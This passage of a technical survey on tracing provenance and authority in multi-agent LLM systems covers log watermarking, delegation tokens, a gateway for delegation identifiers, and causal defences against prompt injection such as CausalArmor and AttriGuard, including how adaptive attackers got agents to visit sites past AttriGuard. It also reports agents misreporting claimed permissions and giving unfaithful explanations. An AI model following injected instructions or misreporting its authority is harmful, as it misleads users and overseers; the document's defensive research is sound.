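The auditor recovers who wrote each passage and the order in which the passages appear. That order need not match the order in which agents called each other, as Nian and colleagues acknowledge. The signal does not show why an agent wrote what it did. In the sales run, the signal could identify the orchestrator as the writer of the sender's brief, which an intact log would show anyway. The orchestrator's key would mark the text containing Bob's name whether the orchestrator copied the name from the document or made it up.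 A brief of about a dozen tokens would also fill less than a quarter of the detector's window.

### Watermarks in a sequence of actions

Sometimes the log survives, but an interested party could have edited it. None of the systems that Wang and colleagues compare is reported to sign its logs or make later changes detectable. In *Trace*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) consider a reseller who passes off a developer's agent as its own and stores all the logs, and who can therefore delete or rewrite entries. Word-based watermarks are little help, because a log of tool calls omits most of the text the model produced.

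The scheme hides a signal in the agent's choices of action. At each decision, the agent assigns a probability to every available action, and the program picks one using pseudo-random numbers computed from a secret key and the preceding log entries. Each action is still as likely as before, but anyone with the key can check whether the choices match the numbers. A second key determines where the program adds a redundant log entry, so the number of entries after each decision carries a second signal. The first signal remained detectable after 70% of the steps were deleted. Rewriting the entries left the second unchanged because it does not alter their number. A reseller can defeat both signals by deleting and rewriting heavily, but this damages the logs it needs for its customers.

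Both signals show only whether a log came from a particular provider's agent. The first is hidden in the agent's choices between actions, so an agent with only one possible action can't carry it. Gao and colleagues counted about 1.4 usable decisions per task in one set of tool-use problems, against 23 to 25 in a simulated household, so an investigator with short runs has to combine many of them. The sender in the sales example had little to do except call its email tool, so its log would carry almost none of the first signal. Even with a longer log, the investigator could confirm which company's agent sent the summary, but not where Bob's name came from.

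## Whose permission a subagent acts under

Even if an investigator could prove that Bob's name came from the document, they would still not know whether anyone had permitted the sender to email him. That depends on who granted which permissions, and a trace or provenance graph may not record this.

### Delegation and authority lineage

A subagent's authority lineage is the chain of grants, or delegations, behind its permission. Bucci and Lu, in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, distinguish authority from capability. A subagent with an email tool is capable of writing to anyone whose address it has, but its authority to do so depends on what somebody granted it. Bucci and Lu add that no automated system creates its own authority, so an authority lineage has to begin with a person or an organisation. The other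 relations can begin elsewhere, since the text of a brief can come from a web page and a habit from training can cause a task.

Web services usually represent a grant with a *token*, a piece of data that a program presents with its request to show what it may do. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020), the standard for swapping one token for another, distinguishes delegation from impersonation. An orchestrator that impersonates the user is indistinguishable from the user, so the mail server's log would show the user sending the email. Under delegation, the token names both the user and the orchestrator acting for the user.

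The token can also record earlier actors. If the orchestrator passes work to the sender, the sender's token can list the user as the person represented, the sender as the current actor and the orchestrator as a prior actor. A service that receives the token must ignore prior actors when it decides whether to allow a request, so this record is not a lineage of authority. Cancelling the orchestrator's token also does not necessarily cancel the sender's, because the exchange does not tightly link the old token to the new one.

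The standard also has no common rules for preserving and checking the chain over several exchanges, as Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*. Their draft proposes several ways of handling the chain, some of which disclose only part of it. A company that receives a request might therefore learn which agent is calling but not which agents came before it.

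Recording the chain does not limit what each agent in it can do, as *Bounded Agents* (2026) stresses. Permission should narrow at every step from user to orchestrator to subagent to tool, but token exchange does not enforce this. The governance framework *SARC* has an explicit rule for narrowing. If A₀ is the set of things the original user may do, and Aᵢ is the set of things the agent at depth *i* may do, then an action at depth *k* has only the authority that all of them share:

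A = A₀ ∩ A₁ ∩ … ∩ Aₖ

Suppose the user may email anyone and read any sales file, the orchestrator may email only company staff and read sales files, and the sender may email anyone but read nothing. When the sender acts for this user through this orchestrator, it may only email company staff. If Bob is an outside contractor, emailing him exceeds the sender's authority, however the brief was worded. *SARC* computes the intersection of these permissions when the agent acts, so withdrawing a permission anywhere in the chain also removes it from every agent below.

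### Why permission and causation come apart

Permission and content follow different paths through a system. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026), a review of 89 sources, recommends drawing two graphs, one of who passed authority to whom and one of where content came from. A document store appears in both because the orchestrator needs permission to read it and the store's text then enters the orchestrator's context.

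A single delegation can also cover causally unconnected actions, and Mishra and Sharad give investigators a way to measure this. They divide the execution graph into connected pieces, with no recorded causal links between them, and count how many pieces contain actions under a given delegation. A count above one means that the delegation covered causally unconnected actions. For example, a user might authorise an assistant to keep the sales team informed for a whole quarter, and a timer might then start a fresh run every Friday. The runs are causally unconnected, but they all use the same delegation.

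Conversely, one connected piece can contain actions taken under several delegations. In the sales run, the user's grant might cover the email to Alice, while the operator has separately authorised the assistant to copy the compliance department. Because one orchestrator handled both in the same run, an investigator who used the trace identifier as a substitute for the grant would wrongly attribute the compliance copy to the user.

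### The non-identifiability proof

A quantity is *identifiable* if the available records determine it uniquely. Mishra and Sharad prove that the assignment of actions to delegations is not identifiable from standard logs. The proof has four premises about what such a log contains:

1. It contains a set of events, E, such as tool calls.
2. It contains the causal links between them, R_causal, such as the parent pointers between spans.
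3. It contains attributes of each event, attr, such as the actor, the action, the resource, the outcome and the time.
4. It contains neither the assignment of events to delegations, R_auth, nor anything equivalent to it.

Logging then amounts to a function F that takes everything true of a run and keeps only part of it. With D as the set of delegations,

F(E, R_causal, attr, D, R_auth) = (E, R_causal, attr)

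In any run with at least two events and two delegations, d₁ and d₂, the events can be assigned to d₁ and d₂ in more than one way. Changing the assignment doesn't change anything on the right-hand side of the equation, so different assignments produce the same log. No method that uses only the log can determine which assignment is correct.

The six spans of the sales run show this. Suppose the user had given the assistant two grants, one for preparing reports and one for handling correspondence. The search, the drafting and the directory lookup might all have run under the reporting grant, with only the sender and its email under the correspondence grant. The directory lookup might instead have run under the correspondence grant, since its purpose was to find an address. Each span's name, parent and time would be the same in both cases. There are 62 ways (2⁶ − 2) to divide six spans between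 two grants so that each grant gets at least one, and in the proof all 62 are compatible with the log.

Mishra and Sharad also give an example with weaker causal records. Within a short time, one agent working for one user reads a document, searches a sales channel in Slack, reads another document, posts a draft summary to the channel and writes a report. Each of the five events has its own trace. Grouping the events by time gives one job, by tool gives two and by trace gives five, and the log provides no basis for choosing among these groupings.

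The proof depends mainly on premise 4. F discards the assignment by definition, so nobody can recover it from what F keeps. The proof also allows any event to run under any delegation, but an investigator can often rule some delegations out. If the reporting grant did not allow email and the mail server enforced this, the email must have run under the correspondence grant. If the user had only one active grant that day, the email must have run under that one.

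None of this refutes the theorem, which concerns the log on its own. The theorem shows that investigators can recover authority lineage from a log without outside knowledge only if the log records delegation or something that determines it. It does not rule out recovering the lineage with outside knowledge.

### What existing logs record about delegation

Premise 4 is already partly false for some logs in everyday use. Google Cloud's *AuditLog* format has a field for the "identity delegation history" of a *service account*, an account that belongs to a program rather than a person. The field lists the identities that acted through the account, in their original order. If an orchestrator used one service account for hundreds of users, an investigator could use this field to separate one user's actions from another's.

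However, the field lists identities, not individual grants. If the same user had given the orchestrator one grant for reports and another for correspondence, log entries for actions under either grant would contain the same list. Another field records which permission an action needed and whether the requester had it, but not which grant supplied it. So Google Cloud's log can often show whose authority an agent used, but not which of that person's grants it used.

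Models are unreliable when developers instead ask the agents to keep track of permissions. In *Deny Without Disabling*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) had agents pass on records of where their material came from and what permission somebody had claimed for it. The agents preserved the origins almost completely, but in 676 of 840 runs at least one of them misreported the claimed permission or how much authority the claim had. The record of origins was complete when the surrounding software kept it instead.

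### A gateway that issues delegation identifiers

Mishra and Sharad propose recording the delegation at the moment of each action, in software that the agents do not control. This software, the *gateway*, sits between the agents and their tools and works as follows:

1. When a user authorises a job, the gateway verifies who the user is and issues a delegation identifier tied to that user and the time of issue.
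2. It attaches the identifier to every tool call that agents make under the grant.
3. When an agent passes part of its authority to a subagent, the gateway can issue a new identifier with a link to the parent delegation.
4. It translates each tool's own names for operations into a few common verbs, such as "read", "write" and "share", so that one search covers many tools.
5. If a call arrives without a delegation, the gateway logs the delegation as "unknown".

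An investigator can follow the parent links from a user's grant to find everything agents did under it or under grants descended from it. This works even if a queue has split the trace, because the delegation links don't depend on parent pointers between spans. The explicit "unknown" also avoids a weakness of traces, where a span that has lost its parent looks exactly like the start of a run.

The gateway has to issue the identifiers itself, because a hijacked agent could otherwise attribute its actions to somebody else's grant. It treats labels from agents as hints and uses its own records when the two conflict. It does not read prompts or message contents, which reduces the privacy problem but means that its log contains no task briefs.

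Many systems already log a session identifier, but this is a poor substitute. A grant may cover several sessions, because subagents and retries can start new ones. The identifier does not link a subagent's session to the one that led to it. A single session may also include several grants, as when a user asks for a sales summary and then authorises the assistant to delete old files. Adding a free-text field named "delegation" would not fix this, since nothing would guarantee that its contents were true or that different tools used it consistently.

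The minimum version of Mishra and Sharad's record has gaps. It requires the delegation identifier, the user and the agent's general identity, but the link to a parent delegation is optional. The identifier of the agent instance is also optional, and without it, two copies of the same agent running at once would be hard to tell apart. Each delegation can have only one parent, but Surapani and colleagues point out that authority in multi-agent systems can also merge from several sources. No field describes what a grant permits, so an investigator has to look up its terms elsewhere.

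### Testing the gateway on simulated companies

To measure how badly investigators do without delegation identifiers, Mishra and Sharad simulated a large organisation with 10,000 users, 100,000 agents and a million files. Between 10% and 40% of users had more than one delegation active at once. Only 60% to 80% of events had a trace identifier, which imitates the patchy logging of real systems. The simulated agents followed three workflows:

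- *Parallel reading*: an agent reads from several tools in steps that do not affect each other, then combines the results.
- *Teamwork*: agents start other agents and pass on some of their authority.
- *Trial and error*: an agent retries failed steps and backtracks.

Three methods then grouped events to reconstruct which ones belonged to which delegation. Trace grouping combined events with the same trace identifier, or the same session or task identifier if the trace identifier was missing. Time grouping combined events that happened close together, using whichever window of 5 seconds, 30 seconds or 2 minutes worked best. The hybrid method started with traces and sessions, then merged those that were close in time and shared a user, agent instance and tool.

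*Ambiguity* is the number of groupings that fit the log, so 1 means the method left only one possible grouping. *Recall* is the share of a delegation's events that the method found. The last column gives the fifth-percentile recall, which shows how the method did on its hardest delegations.

| Workflow | Method | Median ambiguity | Median recall | Recall, 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel reading | Trace | 1 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
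| | Time | 169 | 1 | 0.79 |
| | Hybrid | 1,543 | 1 | 1 |
| Teamwork | Trace | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| | Time | 10,856 | 1 | 1 |
| | Hybrid | 107,718 | 1 | 1 |
| Trial and error | Trace | 1 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| | Time | 130 | 1 | 0.68 |
| | Hybrid | 1,107 | 1 | 1 |

These figures come from the paper's results table. The paper's text differs from the table in two places, where it attributes the ambiguity of 10,856 to trace grouping and the recall of 0.79 to the hybrid method.

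Trace grouping failed on parallel reading and on trial and error. It returned a single answer (an ambiguity score of 1), but that answer usually included only about a twentieth of a delegation's events. An investigator who looked only at the ambiguity score would have wrongly trusted that answer. Trace grouping missed the other events because the typical delegation was split across 35 unconnected pieces of the execution graph in parallel reading and 55 in trial and error.

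On the teamwork workflow, however, trace grouping typically found every event, although it missed at least half in the worst 5% of cases. The simulator gave each delegation in this workflow one connected trace, so the boundaries of traces and delegations mostly matched. Mishra and Sharad regard this as a coincidence of their setup and not something to rely on. The result suggests that a company with well-connected traces and one grant per run could usually manage without a gateway, but the company could not confirm from the traces alone that it met these conditions.

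The perfect recall scores for the time and hybrid methods are limited evidence of accuracy, because recall counts the events a method correctly found but ignores those it wrongly included. A method that put every event into one group would also score 1. Mishra and Sharad acknowledge that these methods group too many events together when a user's delegations overlap, but they do not report how many events ended up in the wrong group.

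The gateway is guaranteed to score 1 on both measures because it recorded the answer when each event happened. That score covers only calls that pass through the gateway, and each call in the simulation had an 80% chance of doing so. The researchers also chose conditions that would expose failures, so the table does not measure how often real companies lose track of their delegations.

In a separate small deployment with real tool calls, the gateway added 247 bytes to each log entry and less than 0.3 milliseconds to 95% of calls. Mishra and Sharad warn that both figures would probably rise at full scale. The overhead seems small for a record that nobody can reconstruct later, but this test did not measure whether the record helped investigators reach better conclusions.

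A determined insider could also use a tool that bypasses the gateway. Those calls would leave no entry, although an investigator may notice that entries from an expected tool are missing. An insider could instead obtain ten narrow grants, each for reading one sensitive document, and an eleventh for sharing the results. Each grant would look harmless on its own, but a search by user would find all eleven because they would be tied to the same person.

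### The sales summary with a gateway

Suppose the company in the sales example had installed such a gateway. The gateway would issue one delegation to the orchestrator for the user's request and a child delegation to each of the two subagents. The log entry for the email would contain the sender's delegation, a link to the orchestrator's delegation and the identity of the user. An investigator could use it to trace the authority lineage from the sender through the orchestrator to the user.

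That lineage leads to the user for Bob as well as for Alice, even though the user never mentioned Bob. Whether the user's permission covered an email to Bob depends on its terms. Permission to "send this summary to Alice" does not cover it, but permission to "send email on my behalf" probably does. Bucci and Lu warn that a technical credential may permit a class of actions without recording the purposes and conditions the person had in mind. The email to Bob would then be within the recorded permission but outside what the user meant to allow.

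If the operator had issued a separate grant for the compliance department's copy, one email to three recipients would involve two grants, but the gateway's log entry has room for only one delegation identifier. Sending separate emails made no difference to the span tree, but it would help here because each email could have its own identifier. The gateway would still need a reliable way to determine which grant each email fell under. If it accepted the sender's claim without checking, the record would be no more reliable than the sender's account of its own work.

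### Different goals under one delegation

Even a perfect record of delegations would not show which goal each action served. Mishra and Sharad describe a case in which a user asks an agent to summarise fourth-quarter sales performance. The agent reads the sales spreadsheet and searches the customer database for market segments. It then opens a table of employees' pay and posts a detailed breakdown to a Slack channel with a wide audience. All four actions have the same delegation identifier.

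Reading the spreadsheet clearly serves the user's request, and the customer search plausibly does. The pay table has no obvious use in a sales summary. The agent may have been comparing sales with staff costs, or it may have picked up another task. The post might have been a clumsy attempt to deliver the summary, or it might have served somebody who wanted the pay data. The shared identifier shows that the agent used one person's authority throughout, but it would be the same in all these cases.

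Mishra and Sharad suggest using the log to flag such changes. For each delegation, a program records which combinations of tool, action, resource type and sensitivity appear in the early steps. It raises an alert if a new high-impact combination, such as sharing data outside the company, appears later and nobody has issued a broader grant since. This method depends on the early steps being normal. If an agent opened the pay table at the start, the program would count that as part of the baseline and raise no alert.

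An alert shows that the agent's behaviour changed, but not why. Mishra and Sharad list harmless initiative, a badly specified task and manipulation by outside text as possible causes, and leave it to others to determine which one applies. To do that, an investigator would have to remove or change something the agent had read and see whether the agent still opened the pay table.

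## Testing which input produced a task

Suppose an investigator deletes the line about Bob from the document, then reruns the model call that wrote the sender's brief. If the new brief names only Alice and compliance, this is evidence that the line had causal influence on the original. Deliberately changing one thing like this, while keeping everything else the same, is called an *intervention*. The same context can produce different briefs, so causal influence means that intervening on an input changes the probability that the model writes the task.

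The result also depends on what the investigator changes. Deleting the line tests whether the orchestrator would have included Bob without it. Changing "Bob" to "Carol" in the document tests whether the orchestrator took the name from there.

### Why the agent's explanation does not settle it

Asking the orchestrator why it included Bob would be easier, but as *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out, a model explains itself in a separate computation that starts from the answer it has already given. That computation need not use the information that led to the answer, and the model may build a plausible story from the answer alone. An explanation that never mentions the document is also hard to interpret, because the model may not have used the document while explaining itself, or may have used it without naming it.

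*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) compared the reasons four models gave for their decisions with the factors that changed those decisions. When a model gave expected value as its reason, its decision changed in the predicted direction in 59% to 88% of tests, depending on the model. But the models also left out factors that changed their decisions and stressed factors that had little influence.

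An explanation is even weaker evidence if someone may have hijacked the agent. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) warns that a compromised model can invent a justification for the action an attacker wanted. Checking an explanation requires an intervention anyway. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) changes one detail of a prompt, then checks whether the explanation's mention or omission of that detail matches whether the decision changed.

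### Leave-one-out ablation in CausalArmor

*Leave-one-out ablation* removes one input at a time and measures how much less likely the model's output becomes. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, use it to catch prompt injections. Their program runs only when an agent proposes a *privileged* action, such as sending a message or writing a file. It treats the user's request and each tool result as separate inputs. For an input X, a proposed action Y and the full context C, the support that X gives to Y is

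Δ_X(Y) = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X)

The support is positive if X made the action more likely. With natural logarithms, a support of 2.3 means that the action was ten times as likely with X as without it. The program then works as follows:

1. A small model computes the probability of the proposed action with the full context, then without the user's request, then without each tool result.
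2. The program calculates each input's support and divides it by the number of tokens in the action.
3. It flags a tool result if the result's support is greater than the user's support minus a margin, τ.
4. If it flags anything, another model rewrites the flagged text to remove instructions. The program also blanks out the agent's reasoning after that point, and the agent chooses again.

The default margin, τ, is zero, so the program flags a tool result only if it supports the action more than the user's request does. A larger margin also flags tool results that come close. Dividing by length makes no difference when τ is zero, because it divides both sides of the comparison by the same number. For other margins, without this division, the same τ would be strict for short actions and lenient for long ones.

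The invented figures below illustrate this for the word "Bob" in the sender's brief, given that the orchestrator has written "send the summary to Alice, compliance and".

| What the investigator removes | Probability of "Bob" | Natural log | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 | −0.11 | |
| The user's request | 0.80 | −0.22 | 0.12 |
| The operator's system prompt | 0.88 | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| The document | 0.01 | −4.61 | 4.50 |

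CausalArmor's rule would flag the document if it scored the word "Bob" alone, because the document's support for that word far exceeds the user's. But CausalArmor scores a whole action at once. Suppose the whole brief is nine tokens long. Removing the user's request lowers the brief's log-probability by 12, because the orchestrator would then have no reason to send anything to Alice, and removing the document lowers it by 4.5. Per token, the user's support is 1.33 and the document's is 0.50. With a margin of zero, the rule would not flag the document, even though the document is the reason Bob is in the brief. An investigator who wants to know where each part of a task came from has to score the parts separately.

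The table includes the system prompt because the formula works for any input. But Kim and colleagues treat the operator's text as trusted, so CausalArmor never removes the system prompt and would not show whether compliance came from the operator.

Its scores also usually come from a different model than the one that acted. Commercial services often do not reveal the probabilities, so CausalArmor uses a smaller open model as a stand-in. Kim and colleagues found that with stand-ins of more than 12 billion parameters, it stopped nearly all attacks on an agent running on Gemini 3 Pro. This is good evidence that small models can detect an injection, where one text typically has an outsized effect, but weaker evidence about an ordinary brief, especially if part of the task came from a habit that the two models do not share.

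Kim and colleagues report that attacks succeeded 0.29% of the time on average across all their experiments. In a harder test, where the attacker could read the conversation and alter the database during it, CausalArmor cut the attack success rate from 89% to 4%. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 74% to 71%. These figures don't measure how often CausalArmor correctly identified the source of a task.

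### Counterfactual replay in AttriGuard

*Counterfactual replay* reruns a recorded step with one thing changed to see whether the same action results. AttriGuard, presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026, is a version of this method. Counterfactual replay needs no probabilities, so it works with commercial models that reveal only their output.

Deleting all external text would be a poor test, because agents need facts from it. An orchestrator without the directory's answer could not email Alice, even though the user asked it to. He and colleagues therefore want to compare the agent's behaviour with what it would do if external text supplied facts but did not push it towards any action. If H is the recorded history and H⁰ is this ideal version, the effect of external text on a tool call c is

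log P(c | H) − log P(c | H⁰)

Nobody can construct H⁰ exactly, and tailoring it to each call would be circular, because deciding which words to weaken would require knowing which words caused the call. So AttriGuard weakens all external text in the same way, regardless of which call the agent proposed, and checks whether the agent proposes the same call again.

For the replay, the program keeps the recorded user request and the agent's past actions word for word, replaces the external text with the weakened version, and prompts the same model for its next action. If the agent instead reran the task from the beginning, small differences in planning would accumulate and might lead it to act differently for reasons unrelated to the external text.

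A language model can weaken the text by turning structured data into plain sentences, turning direct address into third-person reports, and toning down claims that an action is necessary. The default setting uses only the first two. For example, "please send this to Bob too" might become "the document asks for the summary to go to Bob too".

The program then checks whether the original call survived:

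1. If the replay does not use the same tool, the call fails.
2. If the replay uses the same tool with the same arguments, ignoring formatting, the call survives.
3. If only the arguments differ, a language model reads the user's request and both versions of the call, and judges whether the original is consistent with the request.

Requiring identical arguments would be too strict, because a model may word the same email differently each time. In one comparison, this requirement cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 71% to 65%. However, the third check makes the result less purely causal, because it can depend on a model's judgment. For example, if the replay of the sales run sent the email only to Alice and compliance, a model would have to judge whether including Bob was consistent with what the user wanted.

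He et al. tested AttriGuard with four models on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, chat, travel and banking tasks. They report that no fixed attack succeeded and that agents completed about 3% fewer ordinary tasks. An agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 67% of them with AttriGuard and 58% without it. With only 92 tasks, chance variation could easily be as large as the reported loss.

The extra model call roughly doubles the number of tokens. With Llama 3.3 70B, the average input for a task under attack rose from about 23,000 tokens to 45,000, and the average time rose from 14 seconds to 41. Gemini's token use barely rose, because AttriGuard blocked malicious actions that would also have used tokens.

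For the adaptive test, He and colleagues used the strongest weakening and gave an attacker full knowledge of the defence and 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. The attacker succeeded against AttriGuard in 4 cases with Gemini (6.6%) and 6 with Llama (9.8%), while success rates against the other defences tested ranged from 25% to 82%. Allowing 500 attempts on Gemini produced no more successes against AttriGuard.

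All the successful attacks aimed to get the agent to visit a website. The attacker could present the site as a source of further information, which agents often look for without prompting. The agent therefore still visited the site in the replay, and AttriGuard attributed the visit to the user's intent. He and colleagues had also excluded cases where the user explicitly lets outside content decide what the agent does, for example by asking it to complete a to-do list that an attacker can edit. Causal tests work poorly in both situations because the agent needs little prompting from the outside text. The opposite error can also occur. An independent test, *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026), concerns legitimate tool use that causal signals make look like an attack.

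### Duplicated causes and joint causes

Leave-one-out ablation can miss an influential document when another document has the same effect. Suppose two documents each contain an instruction to send Bob the summary. Deleting either one still leaves Bob in the brief, so both score about zero.

Removing any one input would also change nothing if the name came from the model's weights. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a rule that attributes content to the model's own knowledge when no single removal makes the answer less likely. If the content came from two duplicate documents, that rule would wrongly attribute it to the model's own knowledge.

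*Group ablation*, which removes several inputs together, can tell these cases apart. If Bob disappears from the brief only when both documents are removed, they were duplicates, but if he remains, the investigator has to look elsewhere. AttriGuard runs a coarse version of this test by weakening all external text at once, so neither document can make up for the loss of the other. But it does not show which document was responsible, and if the user had also asked for Bob, the call would remain and the test would miss the documents' influence. Another simple check is to change "Bob" to "Carol" in one document. If the brief then names both Carol and Bob, the orchestrator was using that document, even though deleting it made no difference.

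Inputs that matter only together cause the opposite problem. Suppose a document contains an instruction to copy in the regional lead, and a staff list shows Bob in that role. If either text is deleted, the assistant no longer copies in Bob, so leave-one-out gives each text the full effect, and the two scores add up to twice their combined effect. Shah (2026) describes the same double-counting in *Causal Agent Replay*, where two steps of a run cause a failure only jointly.

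*Shapley values*, a game theory method for dividing credit, avoid both extremes. An investigator starts without the inputs being tested, adds them back one at a time, and records how much each addition changes the result. An input's Shapley value is the average change it makes across all possible orders of adding the inputs. The table compares the two cases with invented probabilities. It uses ordinary probabilities instead of logarithms to keep the arithmetic simple.

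| | Two documents each ask for Bob | The request and the staff list lead to Bob only together |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Bob" with neither text | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| With either text alone | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| With both texts | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Leave-one-out effect of each | 0 | 0.89 |
| Shapley value of each | 0.445 | 0.445 |

With duplicates, the document added first gets the full 0.89 and the other gets nothing. With joint causes, the text added last gets the full 0.89. Averaged over both orders, each text gets 0.445 in either case. This split is fair, but it hides a difference that matters to anyone fixing the system. Deleting one text would keep Bob out if the two are joint causes, but not if they are duplicates.

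An *interaction* score recovers the difference. For two inputs, it is

v(both) − v(first alone) − v(second alone) + v(neither)

where v is the probability of "Bob" with those inputs present. The score is −0.89 for the duplicates and +0.89 for the joint causes. A negative score means that the inputs can replace each other, while a positive one means that they need each other.

The number of combinations to test rises quickly with the number of inputs. The orchestrator in the sales example had five items in its context, which makes 10 pairs and 32 subsets. With 30 items, there would be 435 pairs and more than a billion subsets. *TracLLM* (2025), which traces a model's output to texts in a long context, notes that people usually sample random orders instead of trying them all. This keeps the computation manageable but adds sampling error. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026)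 studies how few model calls can approximate all the leave-one-out scores at once. Even with fewer calls, the scores would still be about zero for duplicates.

Kim and colleagues accept that an attacker might spread influence across several texts so that none gets flagged, but they leave testing texts in groups for future work. They argue that such attacks would be hard to write because instructions in ordinary language usually appear in one place. That may be true of attacks, but ordinary office documents often repeat each other.

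### Random variation and earlier steps

A single replay with an altered input is weak evidence that the input produced the task, because the output can also change by chance. If the orchestrator names Bob 90% of the time, about one replay in ten will leave him out even when the input stays the same. Setting the model to always pick its most likely word does not fully solve this. Shah points out that the output of hosted models still varies with how servers group requests and round numbers, and therefore repeats each replay and reports a range. If Bob appeared in 18 of 20 replays, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would be about 70% to 97%, which is too wide to rule out a fairly large effect.

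Noise also affects the more elaborate methods. According to *llmSHAP* (2025), some of the mathematical guarantees behind Shapley values can fail when the model's output is random. In AttriGuard, long tasks give noise more chances to make a legitimate tool call fail. With AttriGuard, an agent running on Llama 3.3 70B completed about 20% fewer travel tasks, which can involve up to 18 tool calls.

The result also depends on where the replay restarts. Suppose the orchestrator read the document, wrote a plan naming three recipients, and wrote the brief several steps later. If the investigator deletes the document but keeps the plan, the orchestrator can still take Bob's name from the plan, so the replay measures only the document's *direct effect* on the brief. Deleting the document and rerunning everything after it measures the *total effect*, which includes the document's influence through the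 plan.

CausalArmor provides some evidence that earlier text can carry influence in this way. When Kim and colleagues cleaned the flagged text but left the agent's later reasoning in place, the attack success rate rose from 0.29% to 1.75%. AttriGuard keeps recorded actions fixed and tests only tool calls, so a plan written in the agent's reasoning could carry a document's influence into the replay.

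Rerunning everything can make an irrelevant early step appear to matter. When Shah redraws one decision and lets the agent continue from there, every later decision is redrawn too, and an important one may come out differently. Shah therefore chooses the latest step where redrawing still clearly changes the outcome, since the agent is committed after that. In the example, this would probably be the step where the orchestrator wrote its plan. This rule finds when the agent settled on Bob, but the investigator would still have to test the inputs to that step to find out which of them led to the decision.

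### From one agent's tool call to a chain of briefs

CausalArmor and AttriGuard were built for and tested on the tool calls of single agents. If an orchestrator starts its subagents with a tool call, the brief is one of the call's arguments, so it fits the same format. But applying these methods to briefs requires extra assumptions.

One assumption is that the investigator can tell when two briefs set the same task. "Email Bob" and "email the regional manager" set the same task if Bob is the regional manager, but "ask whether to email Bob" sets a different one. AttriGuard's third check leaves this decision to a model, and He and colleagues designed it for tool calls, not for paragraphs of instructions.

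The records also have to be complete, including the system prompt and anything the software added without showing the user. The investigator needs access to the same version of the model, or good reason to think a substitute would behave similarly. The context must also remain coherent after an input is removed. If deleting the user's request leaves the orchestrator with nothing to do, the change in its output may reflect the incoherent context more than the request's particular contribution to Bob's name.

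When several agents are involved, an investigator has to test the whole chain by changing the document, passing the resulting brief to the subagent, and letting the subagent run. Testing each link separately and joining the results can give the wrong answer. For example, separate tests might show that the document influenced the brief and that the brief influenced the email's recipients. The document might still have had no effect on the recipients, if it changed only the brief's tone and the list of names came from the user.

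Researchers have developed similar methods for diagnosing failures. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces one step of a failed run, reruns everything after it and checks whether the run now succeeds. It tries several replacements and counts the step as responsible if any works. This helps find a repair, but replacing a late step could fix a problem that began much earlier. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, describes a method called C3, which keeps the history fixed, samples alternative messages from one agent and measures how well the team does with each one. An investigator could sample alternative briefs in the same way, but would have to measure what the subagent did instead of whether the team succeeded.

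Such a test also assumes that the investigator knows every route between the agents. If two subagents read the same web page and both report it to the orchestrator, removing one report may change nothing. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports this problem with cloned agents, where leave-one-out scores collapsed because the remaining clone still made the same contribution. To test the page's influence, the investigator would have to remove it from both subagents' contexts and from any shared files or memory that contained it.

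Replaying the sender also requires safe substitutes for its tools, since a real email account would send more emails. Shah used simulated tools and did not cover real side effects. Even if all these conditions hold, errors can add up over several hand-offs.

### Changing only who supplied the instruction

An experimenter can change a text's apparent source instead of removing the text. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) did this with 450 tasks. Each task called for a single next action, with one correct answer, and included eight removable pieces of context, such as the user's current request, a trusted lookup or an old memory. The researchers added a sentence and labelled its source as either trusted and current or untrusted and external, keeping the wording and position the same. Some sentences supported the correct action, and others supported a competing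 one.

Across five open-weight models, switching the label changed the chosen tool or argument in 5.4% of cases with a competing sentence and 1.7% of cases with a supporting one. In the competing cases, relabelling the sentence as untrusted corrected a wrong choice 4.0% of the time and made a correct choice wrong 1.2% of the time.

In 87% of the competing cases, the models chose correctly under both labels, so there was no error for the label to correct. These low rates therefore do not mean that the models mostly ignored the label. The underlying scores were more sensitive to it. A competing sentence lowered the correct choice's log-odds score by 2.08 when labelled as trusted and by 1.10 when labelled as untrusted, so the untrusted label roughly halved the sentence's influence.

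An explicit policy about which sources to rely on also helped only partly. It reduced errors in the untrusted competing cases from 14.9% to 9.5%, but switching the label still changed about 5% of choices. These results concern labels written into the text, and the audit did not test whether models track the route by which a text actually arrived, such as from a search tool or from the user.

Each decision had eight pieces of context, so the researchers could try all 256 combinations. Pieces that the application's rules did not authorise accounted for 15% of the measured influence when the researchers counted each piece separately, and 35% when they included combinations of up to three. Much of that increase is automatic, because a larger combination has more chances to include an unauthorised piece. In the main analysis, the share was 33%, compared with 26% when the researchers shuffled the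 labels at random. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* cautions that trying every combination is feasible only for short contexts.

The researchers then removed one piece of authorised evidence at a time, with and without the competing unauthorised evidence. In 2.4% of comparisons, the model chose correctly with the full context, wrongly without that authorised piece, and correctly again when the competing evidence was also removed. These tasks deliberately mixed good and bad evidence, so the figure does not estimate how often this happens in real use.

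In one such case, a passenger had authorised two bags, but an old preference was for four. A small model, Qwen3-4B, chose two bags with both in its context, four when the researchers removed the authorisation, and two when they removed both. The preference could determine the action, but an investigator who deleted only the preference from the full context would still have seen the model choose two bags.

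## Why an input can shape a task without authorising it

Evidence that an input shaped a task does not show that anything went wrong. For instance, the directory supplied Alice's address without hijacking the task.

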